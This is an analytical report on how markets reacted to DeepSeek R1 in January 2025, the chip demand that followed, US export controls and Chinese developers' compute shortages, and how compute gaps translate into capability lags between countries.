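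The closing figures in the table come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank, and *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025).

| Company or index | Change on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Vistra (electricity) | −28% |
| GE Vernova (power equipment) | −21.5% |
| Constellation Energy (electricity) | −20.8% |
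| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| SOX, an index of chip companies | −9.1% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| Apple | +3.3% |

Shares in power companies such as Vistra fell further than Nvidia's, so investors must have expected fewer or smaller data centres. If they had only feared that another chip designer would take Nvidia's customers, they would have had no reason to sell Vistra, because data centres need electricity whoever makes their chips.

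Amazon, Meta and Apple stood to save money if AI became cheaper, and their shares rose. Amazon and Meta, which buy huge quantities of AI chips, gained slightly. Apple, which many investors thought had fallen behind in AI, gained more. Shares in large, modestly priced companies, which Morningstar calls large cap value, rose 1.69%, so investors were not selling stocks across the board.

### Would cheaper AI need fewer chips?

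The case for selling Nvidia was that if DeepSeek could train and run a leading model on few chips, other companies could copy its methods and would need fewer chips than they had planned to buy. News reports exaggerated DeepSeek's savings by comparing the $5.6 million cost of V3's final training run with American companies' total spending.

R1's price also suggested a large saving. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for the preview of o1, at $15 and $60. But OpenAI's price included an unknown profit margin, so the price gap does not show how many fewer chips R1 needed.

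The opposing argument is the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because cheaper steam power would find many more uses. Whether the same happens with AI chips depends on how strongly use responds to price. Suppose a new method cuts the chip time for each task by a factor *k* and the price falls by the same factor. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises use by about ε%, then:

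new chip demand ÷ old chip demand = k^(ε − 1)

For a tenfold saving, the formula gives:

| Elasticity | Change in use | Change in chip demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | falls to about a third |
| 1 | 10 times as much | none |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

Chip demand therefore falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. A low elasticity is plausible if people already use AI for most of the tasks they want or have little use for better answers, and a high one is plausible if many uses were too expensive at the old price. For lower costs to increase use, providers also have to pass the saving on to customers by cutting prices.

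If training today's model takes a tenth as many chips as before, a developer can buy fewer chips or use the same number to train a much better model. Competition pushes developers to train the better model, as long as the extra compute still improves it enough to justify the cost.

A shortage of chips would also protect Nvidia for a while. Brian Colello, a strategist at Morningstar, thought demand still exceeded supply, so technology companies would keep buying all the chips they could get even if each chip did more. Morningstar kept its estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share. The stock fell from about $143 at Friday's close to about $118 at Monday's, which took it from about 10% above that estimate to about 9% below it.

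Other analysts also thought the sellers were wrong. The investment bank Jefferies called the reaction "largely overdone" (Fortune, 2025). Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities told investors to buy, partly because he thought no major American company would build on DeepSeek's models (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*). But American companies that ran those models would also need chips, so he could have given the same advice without that assumption.

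Even if cheaper models reduce chip demand, investors should lower their forecasts only for savings they had not expected. Training costs had been falling steeply for years, so an analyst whose forecast allowed for this had less reason to sell.

### Why that Monday?

DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month before the fall. UBS's *Tech stocks slide on DeepSeek concerns* pointed out the day after the fall that V3, too, had been computationally efficient. R1 had been out for a week. US stock exchanges were closed on 20 January, the day of its release, but investors then had four full trading days to react before the weekend.

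Specialists noticed R1 at once, but most people did not. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of the social network, dates the peak of public attention to 27 January, based on app rankings, press coverage and the market fall. Google searches for "DeepSeek" in the US jumped on the day of R1's release, climbed all week and peaked on 28 January. The last part of that rise probably came from people reading about the crash.

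DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American download chart over the weekend. Deutsche Bank told clients that the app's growing popularity had drawn attention to how DeepSeek built the model. Investors learned something new from the ranking about what consumers liked, but nothing about training costs. If anything, a chatbot needs more chips as it gains users.

A 12,000-word blog post may also have contributed to the fall in Nvidia's shares. Jeffrey Emanuel published it on 24 January, making the case for betting against the stock. Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, summarising a MarketWatch article, reports that he saw only 35 people reading it the next day, before two investors shared it with their 1.8 million and 2.6 million followers on X. The post covered much more than DeepSeek. *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* (Willison,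 2025) lists the advantages of Nvidia that Emanuel examined, including its software and the fast links between its chips. Competition in those areas could hurt Nvidia but would not explain why power companies' shares also fell.

Investors had also just raised their expectations for AI spending. On 21 January OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend an initial $100 billion, rising to $500 billion, on American data centres. On Friday 24 January Meta said it would increase its capital expenditure by about half, to as much as $65 billion in 2025, and its shares reached a record high. A fall in expected chip demand lowers a share price more when investors have already priced in years of rising spending.

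Other news explains much less of that day's sell-off. Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), an AFP story, mentions President Trump's Sunday threat of tariffs on Colombia, interest-rate decisions due that week in the United States and Europe, and upcoming results from Meta and Microsoft. None of these would make investors sell chip and power companies while buying Apple. The Dow Jones index, which gives technology less weight than the Nasdaq, was flat at midday.

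Most likely, investors were slow to notice facts that had been public for days or weeks, and then reacted together once everyone was talking about them. R1 added to V3 by showing that a cheap base model could become a leading reasoning model, but investors could have learned that on 21 January.

### What the event studies found

An event study estimates how much a piece of news moved share prices. The researcher predicts each share's return from its usual relationship with the wider market and subtracts this from the actual return:

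abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return. The method attributes the whole unexplained movement to the event, so its results depend on which days the researcher includes and what else happened on those days.

The most detailed event study of R1 is Zhao's doctoral dissertation, *Open-source generative AI and firm value* (2026). It finds that the shares of American companies likely to use generative AI did 1.2% better than those of companies that were not. In a 2025 draft, Zhao used the six trading days from 21 to 28 January and classed 733 companies as likely users because they had mentioned generative AI on calls with investors in 2023 or 2024. The 1.2% amounted to about $200 billion across those companies, and the gain did not reverse over the following month. Companies that provide AI or make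 computer and electronic hardware had an average abnormal return of −4.6%.

In the draft, Zhao also sorted companies by how often they had talked about tariffs, a useful check on the other news, and the difference in returns disappeared. The −4.6% is harder to interpret. The group includes Apple and many electronics companies with little connection to AI, and the figure is a simple average, which gives the smallest of them as much weight as Nvidia.

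Other studies give weaker evidence. *Deepseek’s Launch Market Reaction on American Techology Sector Issuers* (Alkhairi, Yulia and colleagues, 2026) found negative abnormal returns at 11 large American technology companies from ten days before R1's release to ten days after it, and concluded that DeepSeek had disrupted the market. But R1 cannot have caused losses that came before its release, so something else was probably depressing these shares. *Silicon Disruption* (2025) also found a significant negative reaction among American chip companies. *Volatility Clustering in Semiconductor Stock Returns* (Adelabu and Popoola, 2026) found that, between 2015 and March 2025, bad AI news such as DeepSeek's arrival caused larger daily swings in the shares of Nvidia, AMD and Intel than good news did. The size of these swings is a measure of investors' nervousness, and doesn't show what they believed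 about chip demand.

The delay causes a problem for all such studies. A study that measures from R1's release includes a week of unrelated news. Researchers who study only 27 January are bound to find a large effect, because they chose the date for its fall in prices. Taboga measures the change from Friday's close to Monday's and says this is not an estimate of what DeepSeek caused. Release dates also capture only part of AI's effect on share prices. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) found that the shares most exposed to growth in AI use outperformed the least exposed ones even when they left out the weeks of major model releases.

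Taboga learns more by comparing R1 with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Like R1, K3 was a Chinese model close to the best American ones, but Moonshot charged $3 and $15 per million tokens, far more than DeepSeek had charged for R1. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5% both times and the Nasdaq 100 by about 3%. But Nvidia lost only 4.6% after K3, while the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax lost 35% and 17%.

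This supports the view that investors in January 2025 were reacting to DeepSeek's low costs rather than to a Chinese company catching up. The comparison has two weaknesses. Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax had listed its shares by January 2025, so nobody knows how their share prices would have moved in response to R1. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing chip companies in general and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

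### What happened to chip demand

Nvidia's revenue for the three months to April 2026 was $82 billion, up 86% from $44 billion a year earlier. Its shares recovered part of their loss the day after the fall. A year later they were 58% higher than after the fall, according to a Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2026). Because the shares had fallen 17%, this put them about 31% above their level before the fall (1.58 × 0.83 = 1.31).

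The technology companies did not cut their spending either. It rose steeply, although investors had feared cuts. By January 2026 analysts expected capital expenditure of about $475 billion that year from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, or almost $120 billion each on average. Just before the fall, Meta had planned to spend at most $65 billion in 2025, a plan that had seemed large enough to lift its shares to a record. The comparison is rough because it sets one company's plan against an average of four, and the $475 billion was a forecast that includes more than AI chips.

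People also used far more AI. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 7.5 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of closed models from the four leading American developers grew almost fortyfold over those eighteen months, although their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use. Its customers are mostly developers, and some of its growth may come from customers switching from other services.

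Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. The figures fit the paradox, but they don't prove that lower prices caused the growth. Over the same period, models became better at long tasks, and reasoning models and agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own) use many more tokens per task, so chip demand might have grown even if prices had stayed the same. Measuring the elasticity would require separating the effect of cheaper tokens from that of better models. The evidence is enough to reject the sellers' prediction that chip demand would fall, but not to show how much of the growth came from greater efficiency.

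It is harder to say whether the sellers were foolish. Nvidia's later success does not prove that its price was wrong on 27 January, because a reasonably likely outcome may still not happen. But suppose investors thought Nvidia would be worth half as much if cheap models reduced chip demand. A 17% fall would then be justified if the probability of that outcome had risen by 34 percentage points, which is a very large revision to make over a weekend that produced almost no new facts about DeepSeek's costs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later called the market's response a "massive overreaction".

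AI shares fell sharply again in autumn 2026. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would earn enough, and whether election results would slow the construction of data centres. The worry about returns overlaps with January 2025, when some investors thought American companies were spending too much. But the sellers of January 2025 expected companies to buy fewer chips because models needed fewer, while in autumn 2026 the fear was that companies had borrowed too much to buy so many chips. The earlier sellers would be proved right if more efficient models caused chip purchases to fall, which a fall in share prices alone does not show.

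### What a price measures

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect a company to make, with less weight on profits further in the future. Nvidia's expected profit is roughly the number of chips it will sell multiplied by the profit on each. R1's ability to solve mathematics problems affects the share price only if it changes investors' estimate of one of those numbers, and it could raise or lower it. A better model may attract more users, which requires more chips to serve them, or it may show that developers can manage with fewer.

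Share prices are a poor output indicator. The S&P 500 fell by the same amount after R1 and after Kimi K3. Meta's shares rose on the day Alphabet's fell, although both companies develop AI models.

Bond prices show how hard it is to infer beliefs about AI from markets. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 major model releases and found that yields on long-term US government bonds tended to fall around them. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added more open-weight models, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. The size of the movement was not clearly related to the models' performance. Björkegren suggests several explanations, including different beliefs about who will profit from open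 models, and does not rule out that the release dates coincided with other news.

Stock prices are more useful for forecasting AI inputs than for judging a model's capability. The falls in Nvidia and Vistra showed that investors had lowered their estimates of future spending on chips and electricity, and the gains at Apple and Meta showed who they thought would benefit. A forecaster can compare these expectations with companies' published spending plans, which were still rising on 27 January. The forecaster could find out how capable R1 was by downloading and testing it.

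## Did chip access still limit DeepSeek and other Chinese developers afterwards?

Yes, though the shortage affected the service DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals offered more clearly than the quality of their models. In 2025 and 2026 the companies responded slowly to users, turned away customers and rationed free use. Their best models stayed a few months behind the American ones.

### What analysts expected in early 2025

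Two days after Nvidia's shares fell, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that, if DeepSeek's cost figures were accurate, the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. DeepSeek's engineers couldn't just add more chips, so they had to find efficient methods, which engineers with plenty of chips have little reason to do. Brookings argued that once China could make leading chips itself, it would have both the chips and the methods.

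A week later, RAND replied that the controls had not had time to work, because DeepSeek had bought its chips before effective restrictions began. RAND argued that if the US government had stopped H800 sales sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance. CSIS's history of the 2022 rule supports RAND's point about timing.

Lennart Heim, one of the two RAND authors, had made a similar case with Sihao Huang in an article for ChinaTalk. China was still running data centres built before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips each, while American companies were building data centres with hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang thought the real test would come when Chinese companies had to replace or expand their data centres.

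They also argued that controls can constrain a whole industry more easily than a single training run. AI companies typically use 60 to 80% of their compute for deployment, or running finished models for users. Deployment also produces synthetic data for training the next model. So a country short of chips might still produce a few excellent models, but its companies would pay more, grow more slowly and struggle when many users arrived at once.

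None of these authors gave a dated forecast, but their arguments imply different things about the next two years.

| Argument | What it implies for 2025 and 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity makes Chinese developers more inventive (Brookings) | the capability lag shrinks even as the rules tighten | a lag that stays the same or grows |
| The controls need time (RAND) | the lag grows as Chinese companies need new chips | a lag that stays the same for years after October 2023 |
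| The controls mainly limit deployment and experiments (Heim and Huang) | good models, but slow service, shortages and higher costs | Chinese companies serving huge numbers of users cheaply and without trouble |

RAND's argument is the hardest to refute, because its supporters can always answer that more time must pass.

RAND, like Heim and Huang, supports its case with Liang Wenfeng's statement, made before R1 became famous, that DeepSeek's problem was chips rather than money. Heim and Huang also quote him as saying that DeepSeek needed four times as much computing power to get the same results, which they present as a compute disadvantage. But Liang attributed a factor of two of that gap to less efficient use of training data, a weakness in methods that more chips could compensate for but would not remove.

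### Slow answers in 2025

R1 is an open-weight model, so other companies could run it on their own chips and outsiders could compare their service with DeepSeek's. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) made this comparison five months after R1's release. DeepSeek's price was low, but its answers were slow to start and then arrived at about 25 tokens per second. Microsoft charged two and a half times as much and began its answers 25 seconds sooner.

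DeepSeek also limited each conversation to 64,000 tokens, half of what V3's design can handle. At the same price, some competitors offered more than two and a half times DeepSeek's limit.

Making users wait and limiting the length of conversations both save chips. Once a chip has fetched the model's parameters from memory, it can use them for many users' answers at once, so a large batch takes much less chip time per answer than a small one. But in a large batch, each user waits longer and gets text more slowly. Limiting length saves memory, because halving the maximum conversation length halves the cache that V3 has to keep for the longest conversation.

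Zhou and colleagues thought DeepSeek had chosen to serve its users with as few chips as possible and keep the rest for research. Traffic to DeepSeek's website fell, while use of R1 and V3 on other companies' servers grew almost twentyfold. They concluded that export controls had greatly limited China's ability to run models at scale but had limited its ability to train them less, since Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and Rednote had all released useful models. Heim and Huang had expected something close to this.

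Slow service doesn't prove that export controls caused the shortage, though, because the same article describes a similar shortage at Anthropic, which can buy any chip it can afford. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet slowed by 40%, to about 45 tokens per second, as programmers took up the company's coding tool. But Anthropic was getting more than half a million chips from Amazon, while DeepSeek had just lost the right to buy even the H20.

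### V4 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, sixteen months after V3. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 2.4 times as many as V3, and CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind the American frontier. The following month, Liang told investors that DeepSeek's current model was as large as its compute allowed, according to 凤凰网财经's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), a summary of the leaked talk. If so, a shortage of compute limited training as well as deployment.

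V4's price also reflected the shortage at first. Liang said DeepSeek had set it high because it feared too much demand, and later cut it to a quarter of the original. But 李 and 温 quote him as saying in the same talk that demand hardly responds to price, and that even doubling the price would barely change how many tokens people use. Both remarks can be true only if users were much more sensitive to price at the original level than at the reduced one.

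DeepSeek still depended on American hardware. According to a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune (2026), Chinese media reported that Liang had spoken in the talk of relying on Nvidia chips, though Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, June 2026) reported that Chinese chips had succeeded at running finished models but struggled with the more complex work of training.

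Feng's article was about an apparent exception, a Huawei-led team's claim to have post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the team used 1,000 chips and, according to the Shenzhen government, adjusted all of the model's parameters. This is a demanding test of Huawei's software and the links between its chips, because a model that large has to be split across many chips working in step. But post-training usually takes much less computation than pre-training, as it did for V3 and R1, so pre-training a model of V4's size on Huawei chips would be far more impressive. Huawei is based in Shenzhen, so the city government had a reason to publicise the result.

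Liang was more optimistic about Chinese chips than Feng. In 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), he says that their software and tools are fine and that the bottleneck is how many chips China can make. He told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

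In February 2025, RAND judged that Huawei was uncompetitive and falling further behind. It noted that the Ascend 910B was only 1.2 times as good as its predecessor, while the leading chip companies were tripling performance with each generation. A competitive DeepSeek model pre-trained on Huawei chips would be strong evidence against that judgement, but a delivery date is only weak evidence as yet.

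### More money than chips

Liang's claim that money was not the problem became easier to test in 2026, when DeepSeek raised large sums. The first round brought in 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), 40% of it from Liang himself, according to The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology. Fortune reported that he suspended a second round in July, partly out of frustration that his talk had leaked. China National Radio's *调用量冲上全球第一* (2026) cites reports that DeepSeek completed that round in October at 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.6 billion at the same exchange rate), and that the market expected most of the money to go into computing infrastructure.

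Together the two rounds total about $23 billion. At $30,000 for an H100, that would pay for more than 700,000 chips, not counting servers and buildings. Liang told investors that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 H100s. Even allowing for the years it takes to build data centres, the size of that gap shows that DeepSeek has trouble getting enough chips.

Liang's older statement that money had never been a constraint still goes too far, because DeepSeek needed outside investors. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*, trace the decision to raise money to alarm at an American competitor's new model. Keeping up with such models required more money than Liang could provide alone, and he also had to find somewhere to spend it.

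Liang had a motive for stressing compute, since he was asking investors for money to buy it. But he had said much the same before R1's release, when he had no plans to raise funds, and a chip shortage that money cannot fix would not obviously attract investors.

Liang's estimates of the lag deserve more caution. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* that Liang put China 6 to 18 months behind, mainly for lack of computing power rather than talent. 凤凰网科技 gives 12 to 18 months and adds that DeepSeek had a twentieth of its American rivals' compute. By the rough formula based on the rates CSIS cites, that gap should mean a delay of about 14 months, within Liang's range. But outside tests that spring found lags of four to eight months. Liang may have been comparing DeepSeek with American models not yet released, or he may have been making the case for more chips.

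### Companies ration their users

Moonshot charged several times as much for Kimi K3 as DeepSeek had for R1, but even at that price it could not serve everyone. Four days after the model's release in July 2026, Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that the company had stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had outgrown its computing power. This is good evidence of a real shortage, because a company loses revenue when it turns away paying customers.

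DeepSeek's status page listed at least five partial outages or faults between the start of October and mid-November, according to China National Radio, and the one on 15 October lasted five hours. On 16 November, users of the free app and website reported new limits. Some reached a daily quota after less than two hours, and the service accepted at most about 40,000 characters per message. DeepSeek notified users that it had insufficient computing power to continue long conversations that had been inactive for seven days. For some users the cut-off was 72 hours (Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*, 2026).

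These were DeepSeek's first general limits on free use, according to East Money's *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026). The company had restricted repeated requests and some file uploads in May, but mainly to stop automated use of the free service.

Demand had grown quickly. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released on 10 September, handled 15.8 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 14 September and 59.2 trillion in the week ending 15 November, more than any other model. Almost any company would have trouble adding chips fast enough to keep up with demand that nearly quadrupled in two months. The limits therefore show that DeepSeek had too few chips for its users, but not how many more it would have had without export controls.

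DeepSeek may also have had a commercial motive, since companies often limit free use to sell subscriptions. A developer had found code on DeepSeek's website for managing quotas, along with references to a "coding plan", and some observers expected the company to start charging consumers. But DeepSeek had no subscription to sell when the limits appeared, and some of the users who complained said they would gladly have paid. The company gave no public explanation beyond the notices. The new limits did not apply to developers who pay to use its models in their own programs, which suggests that DeepSeek was protecting its paid service.

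### The rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could make up for some of the shortage by renting chips abroad. ChinaTalk estimated in April that these rentals supplied over a third of their available compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) then issued a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips to China.

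The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that exporters need a licence for advanced chips that they know a data centre will use to provide "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. Data centres already providing such computing had until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

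The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives:

1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800 per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A data centre can therefore provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760 H100s without a licence. The 512 H800s that DeepSeek used for R1 would fall below the threshold, and the 2,048 that trained V3 would be well above it. But 760 such chips could do V3's final training run in about five months instead of two, so the rule would have delayed a model like V3, not prevented it. The rule matters more for the larger models of 2026, and it also makes it harder to split a large job among several sites, because the threshold applies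 to the combined total of data centres linked to work as one.

### What developers say the rule will do

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the companies' plans, that Moonshot expected this gap to grow to twelve months or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

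Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One of the sources blamed part of the delay on American companies' improved defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion.

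Moonshot's expectation is a new prediction of output from inputs. It is easier to score than most of those from 2023 and 2024 because it has a specific developer, condition and length of time. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 and K3 in July, so at the same interval the next major model would come out around January 2027. If the interval doubles, the model should not appear before July 2027.

Whether the prediction holds depends partly on which releases count as major. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, less than four months after K3's release. If that was a major release, the company was speeding up just before the rule arrived. The prediction's condition may also never be met, because Moonshot could obtain computing under a licence or from data centres below the threshold. Better defences against distillation could delay its models too, and the two causes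 would then be hard to tell apart.

A longer interval between releases would also increase the average capability lag. If each new model is equally close to the frontier on its release day, the average lag is the lag on that day plus half the interval. Lengthening the interval from six months to twelve would add three months to Moonshot's average lag. The lag for China as a whole would grow less if other Chinese companies released good models in between.

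The sources for these expectations had interests of their own. Z.ai's investors will more readily forgive a delay caused by the US government than one caused by the company's engineers. Reports that the rule and the defences work also help American officials and companies who want to tighten them. These motives matter less because the sources gave a specific number of months, which anyone can check against the release dates once they are public.

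### A lag that barely moved

The lag between Chinese and American models doesn't fit either Brookings's or RAND's view very well. On Raschka's measure, it was about four months when R1 came out and about three in December 2026. One might expect China to have caught up if scarcity gave its engineers an advantage, but it hadn't. It also didn't fall steadily further behind in the three years after the October 2023 rule.

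RAND can fairly object that nobody has tested its argument under the conditions it assumed. Chinese companies supplemented the chips they owned in 2023 by buying H20s and later H200s, renting chips abroad and obtaining smuggled ones. The period after February 2027 should be a better test if officials enforce the new rule and grant few licences.

Heim and Huang's expectations about service have held up best, but low prices and wide use count against their expectation that the controls would raise Chinese costs and restrict deployment. Liang said DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months. If so, it makes a good profit at prices far below those of American companies. V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter in the same month that DeepSeek rationed its free users. Open weights partly explain this, because a developer short of chips can still spread its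 models widely if companies elsewhere run them, as happened with R1 in 2025. The developer then loses customers because of the shortage, but people can still use its models.

There is less evidence on whether chip access limited experiments, because outsiders cannot see the ones a laboratory never ran. Liang told investors that research on reasoning models had needed ideas and only a few chips. He also said that his team knew how to train better models but lacked the computing power.

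## How much can compute predict about a developer's models?

Compute predicts fairly well how far a country's best models will trail the leaders, but it is a poor guide to how good one developer's next model will be. At current growth rates, a tenfold gap in compute implies a lag of about ten months, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. But V3 was ahead of most models trained with similar compute by more than a year of ordinary progress.

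### From a gap in compute to a lag in months

Forecasters often combine the amount of computing and the quality of the methods in one quantity:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If one developer's methods are three times as efficient as another's, it can train an equally good model with a third of the FLOP.

Suppose the leader's effective compute grows G-fold a year, and a follower has R times less but grows at the same rate. After t years the follower's effective compute has grown G^t-fold, so it reaches the leader's present level when G^t = R. Solving for t and converting to months gives:

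lag in months = 12 × ln R ÷ ln G

The growth rates CSIS cites give a G of 13.8, and newer figures are similar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. If better algorithms contribute another factor of 3 a year, G is 15. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts G at about 10, based on chip prices, spending and algorithms, and calls that estimate conservative. With G at 15, a tenfold gap means a lag of ten months.

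*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allows a second estimate, based on measured capability. It fits the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models give an average k of 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units of capability. The best models improve by 0.55 units a year, which makes a tenfold gap worth about eight months. With the lowest and highest k of the three generations, the answer is six or ten months.

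The next table starts from a tenfold gap and G = 15, then varies one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in training compute | 4-fold to 5-fold | 11 to 10 |
| Annual gain from better algorithms | 2-fold to 6-fold | 12 to 8 |
| The same gain, widest range in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1-fold to 50-fold | 17 to 5 |
| Compute gap | 3-fold to 20-fold | 5 to 13 |

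The size of the compute gap matters most, unless algorithmic progress is much faster or slower than the usual estimates. But because the formula uses the logarithm of that gap, even large errors in counting chips have a limited effect on the result.

### Does the formula fit the measured lags?

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year (G = 15), a four-month lag corresponds to a 2.5-fold gap in effective compute, a seven-month lag to a fivefold gap and a 14-month lag to a 24-fold gap. The seven-month average is consistent with the sixfold American advantage in compute that Rhodium Group expects in 2027.

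That match is good but partly lucky, because a country's total compute is a poor guide to how much any one laboratory has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped American developers together probably used less than half. DeepSeek's share of China's compute was much smaller than OpenAI's share of the world's. Liang reported 20,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, less than 1% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated for all of China. If the Chinese government or a large company gave one laboratory a tenth of that total, the laboratory would have 14 times as much compute as DeepSeek, even though China's total would not have changed.

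For individual companies, the formula predicts longer lags than are usually measured. It did so for DeepSeek, based on Liang's claim that the company had a twentieth of its American rivals' compute. The difference could come from distillation or from measuring the wrong compute, since a company's total includes chips that serve users.

The formula also assumes that both sides' effective compute grows equally fast. If the leader's grew 15-fold a year and the follower's only 10-fold, the lag would lengthen by about two months every year. The measured lag has stayed fairly steady, which suggests similar growth rates or a growing benefit from copying. Epoch AI tentatively favours the first explanation, guessing that the overall compute gap between the two countries has not changed much.

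Even the measured lag depends on how it is calculated. Open-weight models' average lag of four months in 2026 corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index. At the long-run rate of improvement of 14 points a year, 8 points would be a lag of seven months. The two figures differ because American models did not improve at a constant rate.

### Can a follower use the leader's methods?

Multiplying compute by efficiency treats the two as separate, but some methods help only developers with a lot of compute. When Sanderson and colleagues trained small language models with various improvements, methods they expected to work at any scale reduced the compute needed by up to 3.5-fold, while methods designed for large models made the small ones worse.

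*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that growing compute may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms, because the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year over the same period. In the extreme case where efficiency depends only on a developer's compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need to grow its compute tenfold to match the leader's current efficiency, which takes 17 months at 5-fold a year. V3 is evidence against this extreme case, since DeepSeek used more efficient methods than Meta with a tenth of the compute.

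### Cheaper models and better models

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two ways better methods affect competition: the access effect and the performance effect. The distinction comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to training data.

The access effect is that a given level of performance needs less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment produces a better model over time, so a company that spends the most can build a better model than any before.

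V3 is a striking example of the access effect because it matched GPT-4o for a few million dollars of chip time. It is not evidence against the performance effect. If Meta had used V3's methods with the compute it spent on Llama 3.1 405B, it would have had about ten times V3's effective compute, which would have given it a lead of about ten months.

The investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 considered only the access effect. People who concluded from V3 that export controls were useless made the same mistake, since a country with more chips can use V3's methods on a larger scale. V3 supports Sanderson and colleagues' narrower claim that hardware limits cannot prevent all progress.

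V3 matters even if the leading developers stay ahead. If a model can help someone design a weapon, the danger depends on what that model can do and how many people can build or run it, regardless of whether a better model exists. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to encounter dangerous capabilities first and others to reach them later.

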